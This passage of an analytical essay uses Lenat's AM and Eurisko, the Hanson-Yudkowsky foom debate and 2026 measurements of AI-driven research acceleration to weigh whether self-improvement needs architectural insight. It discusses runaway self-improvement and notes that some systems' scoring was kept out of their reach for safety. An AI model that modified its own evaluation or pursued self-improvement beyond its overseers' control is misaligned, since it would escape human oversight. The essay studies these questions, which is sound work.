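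The agents also learned something general about making improvements, and built themselves a memory and a record of which changes had worked. Zhang and colleagues moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and froze the improvement procedure. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose by 63 points with the whole transferred agent, 62 with only its improvement procedure, 10 with only its problem-solving part, and 0 with the original agent. This is better evidence of a program learning how to discover than anything Lenat published about Eurisko. However, the benefit was mostly a head start. When the original agent could also revise its improvement procedure, it reached 61% after 200 rounds, against 64% for the transferred agents, and the difference was not statistically significant.

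All four systems left important parts beyond their own reach:

| System | What it could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | one short function | skeleton, scoring, model, search method |
| AlphaEvolve | marked sections of code, some of its own prompts | scoring, remaining code, models, search method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools, prompts and workflow | model, tests, archive, choice of parent agents |
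| Hyperagents | the same, and the improvement procedure | model, tasks, scoring, choice of parent agents in the main experiments |

AlphaEvolve is a partial exception, because it sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on by about 1%, though engineers gave it this as an outside task. Hyperagents could in principle change more than they did, and in a preliminary experiment Zhang and colleagues let them revise how the system chooses parents. The scoring stayed fixed, for both stability and safety. Lenat had likewise prevented Eurisko from changing a small part of itself.

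## What the programs can show about self-improvement

The best-known argument about what Eurisko shows took place on a blog in late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and risks of advanced AI, disagreed about "foom", their word for an AI improving itself, within weeks or hours, until it is far smarter than anything else around. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Eurisko comes up in them as the nearest thing to a real example, and it still has that reputation. LessWrong's page on the program describes it as one of the first recursively self-improving systems, meaning systems whose improvements help them make further improvements.

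### Eurisko in the foom debate

Yudkowsky began with something simpler, an optimizing compiler, which is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Suppose someone runs it on its own code and it becomes 20% faster. It then has time to look for more optimizations, so a second pass may find some that the first one missed. If the extra gains are in proportion, the total speed-up goes from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. If k is the size of each gain relative to the one before, the final speed is

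1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

times the original, or 1.25 times when k is 0.2. It would be 2 times for k = 0.5 and 10 times for k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the gains never level off. Yudkowsky took the letter from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

Eurisko interested him more because it could change the rules it used for changing its rules, which neither people nor natural selection can do so directly. He thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. But its improvements didn't lead to enough further improvements, and it "ran out of steam" even though Lenat had helped to prune its heuristics. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the program made its changes either blindly or by following simple rules. It lacked what he called insight, knowledge about the structure of a problem that makes a wide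 range of searches much cheaper. (His example is calculus, which made many problems in physics easier at once.)

Six days later, in the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", he used the compiler and Eurisko as examples of systems that improve a little and then flatline. Human intelligence had produced both, and the systems' own ability to improve things was so far below human level that they soon ran out of the few improvements they could find. He expected any system that feeds its output back into its own design either to flatline or to take off. Steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

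Yudkowsky's theory predicts that a weak self-improver will stall and a strong one won't, so he didn't treat Eurisko's stall as evidence against foom. The program illustrates his argument but does little to support it, because somebody who thinks that *all* self-improvement eventually stalls would also have expected Eurisko to.

Yudkowsky did mention representation. He wrote that, according to Lenat, most of the conceptual effort in creating Eurisko went into finding a form for the heuristics that let them usefully modify themselves without constantly breaking. This is close to the Lisp-fit explanation, but Yudkowsky didn't connect it with the stall.

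Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had speculated about why Eurisko stopped while ignoring the theory of Lenat, who built it. As Hanson summarized it, Lenat had learned that "architecture is overrated" and that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson thought anyone who considered Eurisko the best AI system ever should take this seriously. He concluded that foom, in which an AI shoots ahead by redesigning its own architecture, is less likely if architecture matters less than people think.

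Hanson's summary fits Lenat's later views better than his earlier ones. In 1983 Lenat rated new slots, a change of representation, among the most powerful remedies for AM's stall. But Hanson quotes a 1993 article in which Lenat and R. V. Guha, a colleague on the Cyc project, wrote that people can get only so far by adjusting architecture and representation without adding content. The claim that architecture is overrated therefore has no more support than the knowledge explanation, which Lenat doesn't seem to have tested.

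Most of Yudkowsky's reply attacked Cyc, whose contents he didn't consider real knowledge. The two men disagreed less about Eurisko than they seemed to. Insight, as Yudkowsky defined it, is a kind of knowledge, so both thought the program had stalled because it lacked some knowledge. They disagreed about whether people could supply that knowledge by typing in facts.

Hanson's broader objection to foom doesn't depend on Eurisko. In a 2010 post, ["Is the City-ularity Near?"], he compared minds to cities, which work well because people get many details right. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly worth more than all the others, and he saw no reason to expect a theory of minds to have a similar effect. He thought gradual improvement would work best because the parts of a mind depend on each other in complicated ways.

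In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a programmer on the discussion site LessWrong proposed rebuilding the program. As far as the programmer knew, nobody had ever reproduced Lenat's results. The programmer asked whether Eurisko might be another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. The programmer later spent half an hour with Lenat's most detailed papers and still couldn't work out what the main loop looked like.

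Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to rebuild Eurisko, and said he was glad that its source code was unpublished. He wanted what he called Friendly AI, which would reliably keep good goals while it improved itself. He thought its designers would need a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. Eurisko represented the opposite approach, "throwing together whatever works until it gets smart enough to FOOM". He didn't think Eurisko had come far enough to be dangerous, but he thought anything even slightly more impressive than all previous attempts had a noticeable chance of going badly wrong.

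In 2008, Yudkowsky blamed a lack of human insight for AI researchers getting almost nowhere, but this doesn't mean he thought self-improvement has to start with deep insight. His objection in 2009 makes sense only if people could set off runaway self-improvement without understanding it. He thought they would need deep understanding to make it safe.

Other commenters disagreed about whether tinkering could work. One compared it to designing aircraft by copying feathers and flapping wings. Another replied that trial and error had produced aeroplanes before anyone could design them from theory alone. A third commenter thought that a rebuilt Eurisko, however crude, would at least provide a data point on intelligence that didn't come from an animal's brain.

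Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated k as a research question, asking how large the returns are when an AI uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. He sketched three possibilities: an intelligence fizzle, combustion and explosion. In a fizzle, k is less than 1, perhaps because the returns grow only as the logarithm of the effort. An effort of 1,000 units would then bring an improvement of about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those would raise the total only to 6.915. In combustion, k is slightly above 1 and growth speeds up gradually, along with the world economy. In an explosion, k is well above 1 and one system gets further and further ahead of everyone else.

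His opening argument for an intelligence explosion comes from human evolution, since natural selection didn't need longer and longer periods to produce each advance in the brain. He also proposed that each side state its theories formally enough to specify which past observations would refute them. Testing such theories against Eurisko would require knowing how much its ability grew per hour of computing, and how that rate changed over the years. Lenat reported only total hours and selected results, so nobody can estimate Eurisko's k.

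Lenat's own work on the program would make this difficult even with better records. Suppose that each round of improvement leads to a next round k times as large, and that a person adds a fixed amount h every time. Progress per round then settles at

h / (1 − k).

With k = 0.5 and h = 1, the pair makes 2 units of progress per round for as long as the person keeps helping. When the person leaves, progress halves every round. To an outsider, the program seems to improve itself for years and then stall, even though k was 0.5 throughout. Something like this may have happened with Eurisko, since Lenat edited its rules every morning during the fleet runs and later moved to Cyc.

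### Two claims about architecture

The claim that self-improvement needs architectural insight may mean that designers must deeply understand how a thinking system should be organised before they can build a program that improves itself, or that the program must redesign its own representation to avoid stalling. Either claim could be true without the other. A designer might start the process by luck, as Lenat did with AM's choice of language, and leave the redesigning to the program. Or a designer with deep insight might choose a representation so good that the program never has to replace it.

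No text from the foom debate states either claim in quite this form. The idea that a program must keep improving its representation is closer to what Lenat and Brown wrote. The table shows what each of the five explanations would imply if true.

| Explanation | Do designers need deep insight to start? | Must the program redesign its representation to keep going? |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | No, ordinary rules of thumb are enough | Only so far as it must be able to read and write its own rules |
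| Lisp-fit | No, since a lucky match will do | Yes, unless people do it |
| Knowledge | No, it needs facts | No, or only as new facts require it |
| Operator-density | No, a few ordinary operators are enough | No clear answer, since it explains only the success |
| Closure | A little, to choose operators that work on their own results | No, if the designer has chosen them well |

The evidence goes against the claim about designers. Lenat had no deep theory of intelligence when he wrote AM, and he later said he hadn't known what made it work. AM never changed its own rules, so it is evidence only about how discovery starts. But Eurisko wrote some useful rules about making rules, such as the one against replacing AND with OR. So modest self-improvement started without much insight into architecture.

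A defender could reply that this doesn't count because it didn't last. The claim would then be that designers need deep insight to start self-improvement that keeps going. That is more plausible, but AM's and Eurisko's early successes are no longer evidence for or against it. It depends on why the programs stalled and whether deep insight would have prevented the stall.

The closure explanation is the only direct support for the claim about designers, and it is weak support. Haase had to understand that Canonize produced objects it couldn't itself work on before he could design a replacement. That was a real insight into how a discovery program should be organised, but it came from a graduate student studying one operator.

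The claim about the program is better supported. It follows almost directly from the Lisp-fit explanation, because a language that suits one stage of the work will stop suiting the work as definitions grow or the subject changes. The heuristics explanation also gives it some support, since AM's rules needed a new form before any program could work on them.

The case for a failure of representation is stronger for Eurisko than for AM. Most of AM's route to the primes used operators that would have worked in other languages, and the later program FERMAT got stuck near the primes even though it had no Lisp definitions. Eurisko's edits, however, rarely worked on code that had not been split into smaller parts.

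### Who changed the representation

The best argument that the program must redesign its representation is that more heuristics were not enough. Adding more to AM hardly helped, by Johnson's account, and Eurisko's attempts to write its own heuristics mostly failed for years, until Lenat divided the code among small slots.

People also made most of the changes. Lenat began dividing up the heuristics himself, Gibbons chose a better level for describing chips, and decades later researchers noticed the symmetry that narrowed FunSearch's search. In all three cases, the program searched well enough, but people had to recognize that it was searching the wrong space.

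This may be hard for a program, because a falling hit rate doesn't show whether it lacks rules, facts or a good language. A program that can't tell which it lacks will probably work on the wrong repair. Lenat knew his programs better than anyone, yet he changed his diagnosis from heuristics in 1976 to representation in 1983 and general knowledge in 1987. If he couldn't settle on a diagnosis, Eurisko, with its few hundred hand-written records, was unlikely to find the right one.

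Lenat himself wrote, however, that suitable slots weren't difficult to find once one looked for them. His method, looking for code that several rules shared, was fairly mechanical, and Eurisko defined some new slots itself.

If the repairs were this ordinary, then redesigning a representation may mean making many modest changes over a long time. Hanson had made a similar argument about tools in general during the foom debate, using the example of Douglas Engelbart, who led the team that developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart had planned to use each improved tool to build better ones. His team had several of the key ideas decades early, yet it never became radically productive. Hanson thought this was because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

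But the words "once one looked" are important, because Lenat had been working on these programs for several years before it occurred to him to change the slots at all. One could call that the deep insight and everything afterwards routine. Still, the idea takes only a sentence to explain: if edits keep failing, change the form of what you are editing. A later designer can read it in Lenat's paper and write it into a program as one more heuristic, without spending years rediscovering it.

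The reply therefore leaves the claim mostly intact but makes it less daunting. Eurisko probably did have to keep changing its representation, and many of the changes were within its reach. The runs don't show whether it could have made the larger ones, such as moving to a new level of description for chips. A long series of small repairs might have led to that new level, or might only have produced a well-organised set of slots for describing devices at the wrong level.

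### Why the programs may support neither side

All of this assumes that the published accounts are good enough to reason from. They don't establish why AM succeeded, so nobody can say what a better design would have changed. Ritchie and Hanna found that AM's published rules didn't fully match the program. Lenat described Eurisko's runs through examples he chose himself and gave almost no counts, so a reader can't work out what percentage of the heuristics Eurisko tried were useful, or whether that percentage was rising or falling at the end.

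Lenat's selection of rules affected the runs as well as the reports. Eurisko may have been weaker than it looked, because a person was doing part of the improving. Lenat may also have held the program back by removing rules that would have been useful later, though that seems less likely, since he could assess rules against the program's aims much better than it could.

AM and Eurisko are also not independent cases. Lenat built both, and Eurisko began with AM's ideas and a condensed set of its mathematical heuristics, so a flaw he overlooked in one would probably have carried over to the other. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that AI researchers had tried for half a century to build a system that would keep improving itself, and had consistently failed. Sceptics had come to call the idea the bootstrap fallacy. But if every design failed, the failures are weaker evidence about any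 particular design, because all the designers may have lacked the same insight, or computers may simply have been too small.

How Eurisko ended is also uncertain. Yudkowsky says Lenat couldn't push the program any further, but the records from the time don't show it coming to a halt. Lenat may have given up on it because he expected it to stall, not because he saw it stall.

These doubts lower confidence in any reading of Eurisko, including the reading that self-improvement needs architectural insight. But weaker evidence for that claim is not evidence that self-improvement doesn't need such insight.

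Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Let the "insight view" be that lasting self-improvement needs deep architectural insight, and suppose that someone starts out giving it even odds. Suppose also that a program like Eurisko had an 80% chance of stalling if the insight view is true, and a 60% chance if it is false, because there are plenty of other ways to stall. On learning that the program stalled, this person should raise the probability of the insight view to

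0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the report of a stall is uninformative, meaning that people would have told the same story, with probability 0.7, whichever view was true. The two likelihoods become

insight view true: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

insight view false: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64

and the probability falls to 0.76 / 1.40 = 54%. More doubt about the report would bring it closer to 50%, but no amount of doubt could take it below that.

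To get below 50%, the person would need evidence that is more likely if the insight view is false than if it is true. Eurisko's success in defining some of its own slots might qualify. If that had a 50% chance of happening under the insight view and a 70% chance otherwise, it would lower the original 57% to 49%. But the report of this success also comes from Lenat, so it may be unreliable too.

Including AM's stall changes little. Two independent stalls with the same likelihoods would raise a 50% probability to 64%, because the factor of 0.8 / 0.6 would apply twice. But if Eurisko was bound to inherit AM's weaknesses, the second stall adds no evidence and the probability stays at 57%.

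The choice of likelihoods matters more than the arithmetic. Both programs ran on computers that were tiny by today's standards. A person who thinks that almost any self-improving program of that period would have stalled should use something like 0.98 and 0.95, which raises a 50% probability only to 51%. That choice is hard to argue with, because nobody had shown that a program of that size, however well organised, could have kept improving.

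### Evidence from AI research in 2026

In 2008, people who wanted to know whether AI could speed up AI research had to reason from examples like Eurisko. Now they can look at companies where AI does some of the research. In 2025, the research group Forethought was already using recent data in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. In Yudkowsky's terms, k could be above 1. The argument was then about future systems.

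METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, was the first detailed outside measurement of this acceleration inside a leading company. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the performance of released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing and staff. The team also used employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people.

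METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

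Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into a forecast for the AI Futures Project, a group that models how soon AI will take over AI research. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is roughly what one gets by giving AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, previously gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

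The size of the change shows how seriously the group took the new evidence. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI again accounts for 80% of the acceleration, that last figure drops to about 1.3, well below the 1.7 used in the new forecasts. Lifland and colleagues published quickly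 and say that their modeling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that these would undermine their main conclusions. Their other methods also give a range of dates. For example, extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

Even so, this evidence is worth far more than a story about Eurisko. Take a rival model that had given a 20% chance to an AI speed-up of 1.7 times or more, against 4% for the AI Futures Project's own. Observing such a speed-up would move someone from even odds between the two models to 83% for the rival. Now apply the same discount as before, with a 40% chance that the report is uninformative, and suppose it would then be 12% likely under both. The answer is still 70%, compared with 54% from Eurisko's stall. (The 20% is invented, and the two calculations concern different questions, but they give an idea of the scale.)

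METR's estimate has some uncomfortable similarities to Eurisko, though. Eurisko did best in the fleet game, where a simulator scored every design, and METR's estimate likewise mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's 80% tries to divide the credit between people and programs, as Lenat did when he gave himself 60% of the credit for the fleet win. METR's division deserves more trust because METR had several kinds of data and no program of its own to promote, but it is still a judgment about work that people and AI did together.

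For the same reason, the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle either claim about architecture. Anthropic's researchers could still supply any insight that its models lacked. METR measured the combined progress of researchers and models, so the faster pace could come from a larger k in the earlier formula or from people getting more done each round. The lack of an obvious bottleneck doesn't rule out a later stall either. AM produced its best concepts early, and Lenat couldn't have predicted from its first results that it would soon run out of good ones.

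AM and Eurisko still give us a reason to ask who changes the representation when a search stops working, but they are weak evidence of how often modern AI will run into that problem. Their stalls might shift a careful person's forecast for self-improving AI by a few percentage points, and they shouldn't outweigh a measured change in the pace of research. A better test would be to track that pace as a company hands the choice of research directions to its models. If the pace kept rising while people supplied fewer and fewer of the new ideas, that would be strong evidence against the claim that designers must provide the deep insights. If it fell and recovered only after people changed how the problem was set up, Lenat's experience with the slots would look much more relevant than it does now.
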